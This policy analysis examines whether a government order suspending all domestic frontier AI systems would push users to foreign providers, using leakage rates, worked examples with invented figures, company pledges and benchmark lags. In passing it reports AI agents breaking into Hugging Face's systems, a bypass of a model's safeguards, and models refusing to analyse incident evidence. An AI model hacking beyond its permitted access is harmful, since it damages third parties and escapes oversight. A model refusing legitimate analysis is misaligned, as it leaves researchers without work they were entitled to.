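# Government-ordered suspension of AI systems and the shift to foreign providers

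## What an industry-wide suspension is and what counts as leakage

A suspension order is a binding government instruction to stop training, offering or using certain AI systems for a time. An industry-wide suspension is an order that binds every domestic company with a system of the defined class. The usual argument for one is that a company that stops alone loses customers to rivals that continue, and a government can prevent that loss by stopping the rivals too. The usual objection is that customers can also switch to foreign providers. Activity that moves abroad in this way is called leakage, a term from climate policy, where it means pollution that shifts to countries with laxer rules.

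Suppose government testers find that a class of AI models can break into hospital and power-company networks with little human help, and that the models' safeguards fail. Four domestic companies offer such models. The government could ask the company whose model did worst in the tests to switch it off. That company would immediately lose revenue, its customers would move to the other three, and most of the danger would remain. Or the government could order all four companies to suspend their models at the same time. No domestic company would then gain an advantage over another, but customers could still open accounts with foreign providers or download foreign models and run them on their own computers.

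Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, makes a similar point. The newspaper Dawn quoted it as saying that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" than a joint one, since it mostly changes who is in front. The economist Li Gan tries to estimate this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three laboratories racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains by arriving early and bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its own speed adds. The racing laboratories cover the final stretch in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on the share of computing they put into research. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. The figures come from an illustrative scenario, and the model leaves out revenue from customers, so it is more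 relevant to the loss of a technical lead than to the loss of business.

### What an order can stop

A government order can stop one of several activities involving an AI system and let the others continue. The first is training, the long computation that sets a model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A company can then use the finished model internally, for instance to write its own software or help design the next model. It can also sell access to businesses that build products on the model, and offer it to the public as a chatbot.

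Two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would authorize different kinds of suspension. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend all or part of a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model, with the option of limiting the suspension to particular groups of people, purposes or means of access. It defines deployment as making a model available outside the company, which covers both business customers and the public. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to systems already in service. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. Both bills provide for orders to one company at a time, so a government that wanted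 an industry-wide suspension under either would have to issue separate orders, each with its own finding of danger.

The speed of leakage depends largely on which activity the government suspends. If it halts training, customers keep their existing service and have a reason to leave only once foreign models become clearly better. If it halts sales, customers need a replacement immediately, though the laboratory may still train and use its models internally. Both orders restrict suppliers, and only a ban on use would cover people who switch to a foreign model. Such a ban is much harder to enforce because the government would have to monitor millions of users instead of a handful of companies.

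A suspension may be partial even if every domestic supplier obeys it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examines AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. Control over an agent is divided among the model's developer, cloud companies, the businesses that deploy it and their users, so stopping it at one of these points may leave the activity running elsewhere.

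The effect of a suspension also depends on who holds the model. A provider is the company that offers a model or a service built on it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time; the FRONTIER Act sets the threshold at more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. Most providers of such models keep the parameters, or weights, on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains that the weights of a model served this way never leave the company. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts how Anthropic, under a US government order in June 2026, withdrew its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers within hours.

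*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) defines "open-weight" as making trained weights available for others to download, run and adapt without continuing to depend on a central provider. A suspension order can stop the developer from releasing the next version, but it cannot switch off the copies already on other people's machines.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is activity that an order stops at home and that reappears, because of the order, with foreign providers or on foreign models. The leakage rate expresses it as a fraction:

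leakage rate = rise in foreign-supplied use caused by the order ÷ fall in domestically supplied use caused by the order

"Foreign-supplied" covers both a service run by a foreign company and a foreign model run by someone in the suspending country. Much of the difficulty is in determining how much foreign use was "caused by the order". If foreign services were already gaining 15 units of use a month and gain 85 in the month after an order, the order accounts for 70 of them. The other 15 would have come anyway, so counting all 85 as leakage would overstate it.

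In a hypothetical example, domestic companies supply 100 units of use of the covered systems, meaning those in the class the order defines. A unit might be a billion tokens a day. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word, that companies use to measure and bill model use. After the order, 30 units of use stop because people do the work by hand or put it off. Another 45 move to foreign services, and 25 move to foreign open-weight models running on domestic hardware. Foreign-supplied use has risen by 70 units and domestic supply has fallen by 100, so the leakage rate is 70%.

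Some users will make do with a domestic model too weak to fall within the order's class. This is substitution and does not count as leakage, because the use stays with a supplier that the home government can inspect, regulate and, if necessary, stop. Customers who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could do this without changing company, since the order did not affect access to Anthropic's other models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the right-hand column below, 40 of the 100 units go to such a model and the remaining 60 divide in the same proportions as before.

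| Invented figures, in units of use | No domestic substitute | With an uncovered domestic model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered use before the order | 100 | 100 |
| Moves to the uncovered domestic model | 0 | 40 |
| Ceases | 30 | 18 |
| Moves to foreign services | 45 | 27 |
| Moves to foreign open-weight models run at home | 25 | 15 |
| Fall in domestically supplied use | 100 | 60 |
| Rise in foreign-supplied use | 70 | 42 |
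| Leakage rate | 70% | 70% |

The leakage rate is the same in both columns, but far less use has moved abroad in the second, so readers need to see the quantity alongside the rate. An order that covers a wider class of systems catches more of the danger, but it also removes domestic substitutes that would have kept users with domestic providers. The rate can exceed 100% if foreign services are cheaper and people who switch use them more than they used the domestic ones.

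### Four channels

The most familiar route is for a domestic user to switch to a foreign service, which requires only a browser and sometimes a means of payment. Domestic law has limited reach here. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, finds that a domestic regulator has direct authority over users and deployers inside its territory but binds foreign providers only when they sell into that territory or operate there. A foreign company that merely serves whoever visits its website therefore has very little to lose by ignoring an order, unlike one with a local office and local subscribers.

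Leakage also occurs when foreign customers of home companies switch to foreign rivals. A bank in São Paulo that has built its customer service on a US model loses it the day a US order stops its sale, and has no particular reason to choose another American one. Nothing crosses the US border when the bank signs with a Chinese or French provider, so US border controls don't apply. A government that counted only its own residents' visits to foreign services would miss this part of the leakage, which could be large for companies that sell worldwide. In the example above, the 45 units that go to foreign services come from both home users and customers abroad.

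Firms, staff and computing can also move abroad. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), an early proposal to regulate AI through the companies that rent out computing power, warned that developers and cloud companies might relocate or shift their workloads to places with lower standards. OpenAI has also warned of "regulatory arbitrage", and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites that warning as an example of the reasoning it argues against. Moving takes longer than opening an account with a foreign provider, and a company is unlikely to move over a suspension of a few weeks. It would more plausibly move because it expected repeated orders.

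A move abroad may also fail to escape the order. Orders under the FRONTIER Act would bind a developer's affiliates and successors, so a developer could not avoid one by handing its model to a foreign subsidiary. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, suggests that the US government could potentially exert far-reaching influence through the American companies that operate some of them, though it would probably have to negotiate this with the host countries. The leakage rate counts only use, so training that moves abroad needs a separate measure, such as the number of computing operations.

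The use of foreign open-weight models on domestic hardware is the hardest form of leakage to detect. Once someone has downloaded a model, perhaps before the order, they can run it without sending requests to a provider or being billed. Gomes points to free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed versions of these models on ordinary computers, without the monitoring that a cloud service allows. He argues that restricting AI without offering a supervised alternative moves activity from places auditors can partly see to places they can hardly see at all. His evidence is indirect and includes a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that staff in their organisations were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey is evidence that people evade workplace bans, but it doesn't estimate how much use would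 move abroad if a whole national industry stopped. The order also can't reach old copies of a domestic open-weight model, but their continued use isn't leakage because nothing has passed to a foreign supplier.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are three competing views on whether an industry-wide suspension works. The first is that it works because it applies to all domestic competitors at once. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* reasons this way about the milder case of government review before release, where most businesses that build on frontier models would be "waiting together". The second is that leakage defeats the order. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes this fear to US laboratories and policymakers, who expect a slowdown by the United States alone to cede the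 frontier to China. The third is that a domestic suspension works only if border measures put foreign suppliers under the same restriction.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that the recitals of the EU's AI Act already extend it to providers in other countries whose systems' output is intended for use in the Union, expressly to prevent circumvention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers whether the United States would have to make other countries halt too, since a purely domestic pause is unlikely to stay stable while they advance.

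The most basic disagreement among these views is over which companies and activities an order can reach, and whether anything can be done about weights that people have already downloaded. They also differ on how much use would move to foreign providers, which depends on how good the substitutes are and how hard it is to switch. Border measures work only to the extent that a state can block foreign services its residents want to use.

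The leakage rate alone is a poor guide to whether the use that moves abroad undoes the gain in safety. Seventy units of use on a weaker foreign model may be much less dangerous than the same seventy on the suspended model, or more dangerous if the foreign provider has weaker safeguards. The danger may also change as foreign models catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which a foreign rival starts six months behind a leading country that halts alone, and needs 12 months to catch up. It takes that long because about four fifths of the rival's initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader, and that source dries up as the gap closes. On those assumptions, people who switch to foreign models in the first weeks would be moving to less capable ones.

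## The view that ordering every firm to stop removes the penalty

People who think an industry-wide suspension would work argue from equal treatment. A company may accept a loss that its rivals share, they say, even if it would refuse one from which its rivals profit. AI companies' own staff have described the pressure against stopping alone. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading laboratories, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the automation of AI research. It says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration that automation could bring. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

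### What a company loses by stopping alone

When only one company switches off its best models, its customers need a replacement, and some will stay with whichever rival supplies it. The company loses the income from those models but still has to pay for staff and computing. Researchers who want to work on the newest models may leave, and investors may prefer a competitor that is still growing. If the company has also stopped training, its rivals gain on it technically.

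An order that binds every domestic company prevents domestic rivals from gaining at each other's expense. Customers and researchers cannot move to another domestic supplier of covered systems, and if the order covers training, no domestic laboratory pulls ahead. But the companies do not recover the income they lose during the suspension. Investors would have less reason to favour one domestic laboratory over another, but they could sell their shares in all of them. That would matter a good deal in the United States, where, according to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market rests on expectations about AI.

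The loss of staff may be the weakest item on the list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice. A company that stopped for safety reasons might attract some researchers as well as lose some.

### A 30-day suspension in figures

Suppose four domestic companies each have 1,000 business customers, and each customer pays $100,000 a month for covered systems. Company A switches its systems off for 30 days and loses a month's sales, or $100 million. When service resumes, 600 of its customers come back. The other 400 have signed with rivals, 320 with domestic ones and 80 with foreign ones, and stay away for the next 12 months. This costs A another $480 million.

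Suppose the government orders all four companies to stop for the same 30 days. The 320 customers who would have moved to a domestic rival can't, so in this example 240 of them wait and the other 80 join those who go abroad.

| Invented figures for company A | A stops alone | All four stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost during the 30 days | $100 million | $100 million |
| Customers lost to domestic rivals | 320 | 0 |
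| Customers lost to foreign rivals | 80 | 160 |
| Sales lost over the next 12 months | $480 million | $192 million |
| Total loss | $580 million | $292 million |
| A's customers after the restart | 600 | 840 |
| Each domestic rival's customers after the restart | about 1,107 | 840 |

The order halves A's loss and leaves A level with its domestic rivals. It saves A less than the $384 million those rivals would have taken, because a quarter of the customers who would have switched to them go abroad instead. If all 320 of those customers had gone abroad, A would have lost $580 million with or without the order, and the order would have protected only A's rank at home. The order therefore always keeps a company from falling behind its domestic rivals, but it reduces the company's financial loss only to the extent that customers wait.

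The order costs the industry as a whole much more than A stopping alone. Under the order, the four companies together lose about $1.17 billion, whereas most of what A loses by stopping alone goes to its domestic rivals. But the order suspends four dangerous systems instead of one.

The table leaves out the harm to users. Perez recounts that Anthropic had supplied Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers before the US order of June 2026, and that they lost it along with everyone else. Under an industry-wide order, such users could not turn to another domestic model of the same class.

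### What the companies have said

Several AI lab heads have said they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that "a slightly slower pace" would be good but would need coordination, according to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), reports that Hassabis also said that month he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. It quotes Amodei as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. By July, Hassabis was calling for government oversight and potentially a mandated pause, Semafor reported.

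Anthropic made the most explicit offer, saying in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), competition law specialist Nicholas Felstead stresses how unusual it is for a market leader to say publicly that it would halt work on its most lucrative products.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) set out a more detailed plan in September. The first step is to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's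 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* how quickly endorsements followed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the laboratory SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that afternoon, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct, though he thought the details needed work.

These statements support the claim that a firm is penalized for stopping alone more firmly than they support ordering every firm to stop. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, which is much less than a domestic suspension order. None of them proposed switching off services that customers already use. Several of the offers also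 depend on what other countries do, which one government can't control by giving orders to its own companies.

The offers also leave unclear which problem an order would solve. Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, so a promise to stop cannot be relied on without a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic's offer describes an easier situation, an assurance game, in which each company would prefer to stop if it could be sure the others had. Reliable inspection might then be enough.

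Some critics doubt that the offer is sincere. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. One strength of the view is that a binding order with penalties would work whether or not the companies are sincere.

### The argument for compulsion

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, argues that voluntary promises have already failed. In an open letter of 10 August 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, he quotes each company's pledge (Sanders, 2026). Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk it could not mitigate, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" at a critical threshold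 until strong safeguards were in place. Sanders writes that the threshold has been reached and the companies are still racing.

Each pledge was conditional, and in the passages Felstead quotes, nobody outside the company decides whether the condition has been met. The letter therefore doesn't prove that the companies broke their promises, but it does show that a promise does little to restrain a company that decides for itself whether the promise applies. He also gives an older example from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, asked all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no laboratory paused.

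Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, want Congress to replace the promises with a rule for everyone. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence permanently. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes this as holding the laboratories "to their words". Individuals who evaded the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the idea, one of whom said he was not speaking for his employer.

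Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, argue for compulsory shutdown on other grounds. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), they point out that no law requires developers to keep a working way to shut down their models, and that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June. But orders under their AI Kill Switch Act would go to one company at a time, so the bill would not provide the equal treatment that is supposed to remove the commercial penalty.

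Competition law is another reason to prefer a government order to a private agreement. US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that courts might treat a joint pause this way, and that the features that make a pause credible, such as inspection and penalties for defectors, would also help prove an illegal agreement. He argues that a statute requiring the companies to stop would largely remove the problem, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy.

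Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, alleging that the companies' public statements amounted to an agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the companies' conduct.

### Whether the main rivals are domestic

The argument is strongest if most of the penalty comes from companies that the government can also stop. There is some evidence for this at the top of the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for market share and investors' money, with Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. The closest substitute for one of these companies' models will often be another's, so a US customer looking for a replacement will often find it within this group.

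Yet no one quoted here estimates how much of the penalty comes from foreign rivals rather than domestic ones, and the companies consider the foreign part important. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would have to involve well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries". Amodei says the American lead over Chinese projects limits how far democracies can slow down. The foreign share of the penalty probably also grows with the length of the suspension, because foreign laboratories have more time to catch up.

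The penalty may also be smaller than the argument assumes, at least for short stops. Altman said that OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so one laboratory did stop alone for a while. Amodei claims that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz partly agrees, concluding in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

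### Obeying the order and restarting

The companies would probably obey an order to withdraw a service. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the June directive but took its models offline anyway. OpenAI protested but delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, although Perez notes that the request rested only on voluntary agreements. However, both interruptions lasted only weeks, and anyone can see whether a public service is running.

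A halt to training or internal use is harder to check, and a firm gains more by cheating when every rival has stopped. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic's proposal, which includes a way to ensure that nobody could use a joint slowdown to "jump ahead in secret". Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. In the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

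Restarting is a harder problem, because the penalty can return if companies restart at different times. Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the public on 1 July after training a filter that blocked the known way around its safeguards. Suppose the government lifts an industry-wide order in the same way, company by company, as each one fixes its model. If company A needs 30 days longer than the others, it will be the only one of the four without a product for those 30 days, and customers who had waited for it can sign with a domestic rival. The government could instead hold everyone back until the slowest company is ready, but a company would then gain nothing by fixing its model quickly.

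The companies' relative technical positions would shift too. If the order suspends sales but permits training, the company closest to finishing its next model returns with a better product. If it suspends training, a company that completed a training run the week before has an advantage over one that was halfway through.

### Equal orders with unequal effects

Even an order that stopped every company at the same time would hurt some more than others. Two companies might each earn $100 million a month from covered systems, but one earns $110 million in total and the other, which also sells advertising and office software, earns $2 billion. A suspension of sales would remove 91% of the first company's income and 5% of the second's. The first might run out of money during a long suspension that would barely affect the second.

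A halt that covers only training favours whichever company is ahead. The leader keeps its customers and its position, while a newer laboratory that has yet to release a competitive model must pay its staff without being able to finish one. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's June offer, calls it "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in to have its competitors pause development. In September, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

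The objection gives a reason to distrust the leaders' enthusiasm, but customers still can't move to a domestic rival that has also stopped. The objection matters more for the design of the order. Some AI bills apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the legal publication Lawfare, though startups dispute that this frees them from the burden. A suspension order with the same exemption would let a small company keep selling a comparable model, and the larger companies would again lose customers to it.

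## The view that users and developers will move abroad

In the 30-day example above, three quarters of the customers who could no longer switch to a domestic rival waited for the service to return. Opponents of a suspension expect far more of them to go abroad. Anang Mittal, who used to work for the Republican leaders Mike Johnson and Mitch McConnell, argues in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that Americans would use as much AI as before, but would have "less American AI" and depend more on Chinese technology. AI companies have made a broader version of this argument against regulation in general. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 submission to the US government, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI's warning of "regulatory arbitrage" likewise depends on the idea that businesses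 will choose the country with the lightest rules.

The argument has four premises. Foreign models are close substitutes for American ones. They are cheap and easy to access. Nobody can recall open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Finally, a country does not regain the customers and technical lead it loses during a suspension, so a temporary order does lasting damage.

### How close the substitutes are

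Most of the close substitutes are Chinese. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. Even the food-delivery company Meituan released one in June 2026. A US order to a few companies could therefore take the leading American models off the market while leaving customers with many Chinese suppliers.

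The strongest evidence for this premise came in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one ranking of text models and cost 40% less. In October, the testing company Artificial Analysis placed K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model (Park, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*, 2026).

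A model can score only slightly below the best American or closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) and still lag by months, where the lag is the time since those models performed as well as it does now. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the leading US model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. A month later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The table compares that estimate with those in *Open-weight models*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute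 (AISI). GLM is the model family of the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Measured by | Models compared | Skill | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | Overall index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
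| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and closed models | Hacking | 2026 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Overall measure | April 2026 | About 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it would perform on a customer's own work.

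A lag of about seven months would be tolerable for much office work and programming, since businesses were paying for models of that quality seven months earlier. The lag matters more for the skills most likely to prompt a suspension. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. The first premise is sound for ordinary customers, but weaker for the small group who need the most dangerous capabilities, including the defenders who lost access to Mythos 5.

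### Price and the rise of Chinese models

DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a list price of $3.48 per million output tokens in June 2026, and Anthropic's Fable 5 had a list price of $50, about 14 times as much (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). But models need different numbers of tokens for the same job, and Fable 5 was unusually expensive for an American model. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the cost of completing a task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $2.75 for Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.04 and scored slightly higher than Kimi K3. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.21, less than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $0.32. Price alone would therefore push few customers abroad if an order left cheap domestic models on sale.

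The most-quoted evidence that people will switch comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), a Lawfare article, reports that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's token traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). It was the 30th week in a row in which Chinese models had processed more tokens than American ones.

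But OpenRouter's users are not typical, because most are developers who chose a service built for comparing and swapping models. The figures exclude people who use a chatbot's own app and businesses, such as banks, that buy directly from Anthropic or through a cloud contract. These customers would probably find it harder to move, or be slower to consider it.

Counting tokens also favours cheap models. At the June list prices, $1,000 buys 20 million output tokens from Fable 5 or about 287 million from DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so a developer who split spending equally between the two would get 93% of the tokens from DeepSeek. The platform's spending data are quite different from its token counts. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (Chen, 2026) reports that in the largest category, writing software, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro came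 second with 10.1%.

Chinese models gained most of this share while American ones were still on sale, so the long rise is not leakage either. Still, the rise makes it plausible that developers would switch during a suspension.

### Models that no one can recall

Many businesses already rely on downloaded models, which a suspension order can't switch off. Mittal writes that about seven in ten new open models released in 2026 build on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and that American companies sell products based on modified versions of these models. An order to American developers would not interrupt those products, and the companies selling them could offer them to customers whose usual service had been suspended.

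Mittal also describes a small case in which researchers switched models without a government order. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July, and researchers wanted to use AI to analyse the evidence. Anthropic's models refused to examine the data, so the researchers used GLM-5.2.

The premise is weaker for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most people who wanted to use it would have to rent it from a company with a data centre, and a government can find and regulate such companies within its territory. Smaller models can run on personal computers but are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match frontier performance. The copies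 that are hardest for a government to control are therefore not usually the best substitutes.

### Customers and a lead that may not return

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses learned from the US order of June 2026 that depending on American AI is risky. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model that no government could withdraw. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would "definitely be exploring" models from outside the United States, including those from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. The US government seems to have taken the danger seriously. Hajdari reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in July to push back against talk of a US "kill switch".

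Most of this evidence consists of predictions and sales pitches from the days and weeks after the order. It shows that buyers had a reason to look elsewhere, but not that those who left stayed away. The June order also required Anthropic to deny access to foreigners, and a safety suspension that treated American and foreign customers alike might cause less resentment. But it would also leave customers with fewer American options. After losing Mythos, Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences, which an industry-wide suspension would have ruled out.

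A suspension could also reduce the country's technical lead, depending on whether the order stops training. If domestic laboratories are seven months ahead and foreign laboratories keep up their pace, a seven-month halt in training would erase the lead, and a 30-day halt would erase about a seventh of it. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because foreign laboratories learn a good deal from the leader's models and would progress more slowly without new ones. A suspension of sales that let training continue might reduce the lead only slightly, at least until the lost revenue began to limit research.

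Researchers may leave too. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. According to Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and interned at Google Brain and Meta, then turned down a job at Apple and returned to China. His career shows that a researcher can leave and build a serious rival. He left without a suspension to push him, and a long halt to training would give others an additional reason to go.

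### Whether chip controls backfired

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Opponents of a suspension can cite the result as a warning against denying customers American technology. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening controls failed to keep China behind and may have sped up its progress, by forcing Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. When the United States later allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government discouraged its laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the domestic chips they could get.

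Recent reporting suggests that the controls have not simply backfired, because China's AI industry is not fully self-sufficient. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai is also behind schedule with its next flagship model. One source attributed this partly to American companies' defences against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers.

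Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. Nobody knows how long the lag would have been without the chip export controls. The controls may well have slowed Chinese laboratories for several years while also encouraging China to make its own chips. Rostoum holds roughly this view. She thinks the controls gain the United States a few years, and that Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American suppliers can.

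Chip controls are also only loosely comparable to a suspension. The controls deprive Chinese developers of hardware they need, whereas a suspension would remove their strongest competitors without affecting their supplies. In both cases, buyers invest in alternatives when they expect to be cut off again, but a single interruption of a few weeks would give them much less reason to do so than years of tightening controls.

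### Replies to the argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects three assumptions that he says the belief depends on: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

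His reply on the first assumption partly supports the other side. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads disappear that quickly, a suspension gives up a lead the country would soon have lost anyway. But the narrower gap also gives customers close substitutes, which makes leakage more likely.

On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This evidence is about rules that companies can follow while they keep selling, so it is little help in judging an order to stop selling. His objection to the third assumption applies more directly to such an order. Losing market share is a commercial harm, and it becomes a security harm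 only if the use that moves abroad, or the foreign progress it pays for, is dangerous enough to outweigh the harm the suspension prevents.

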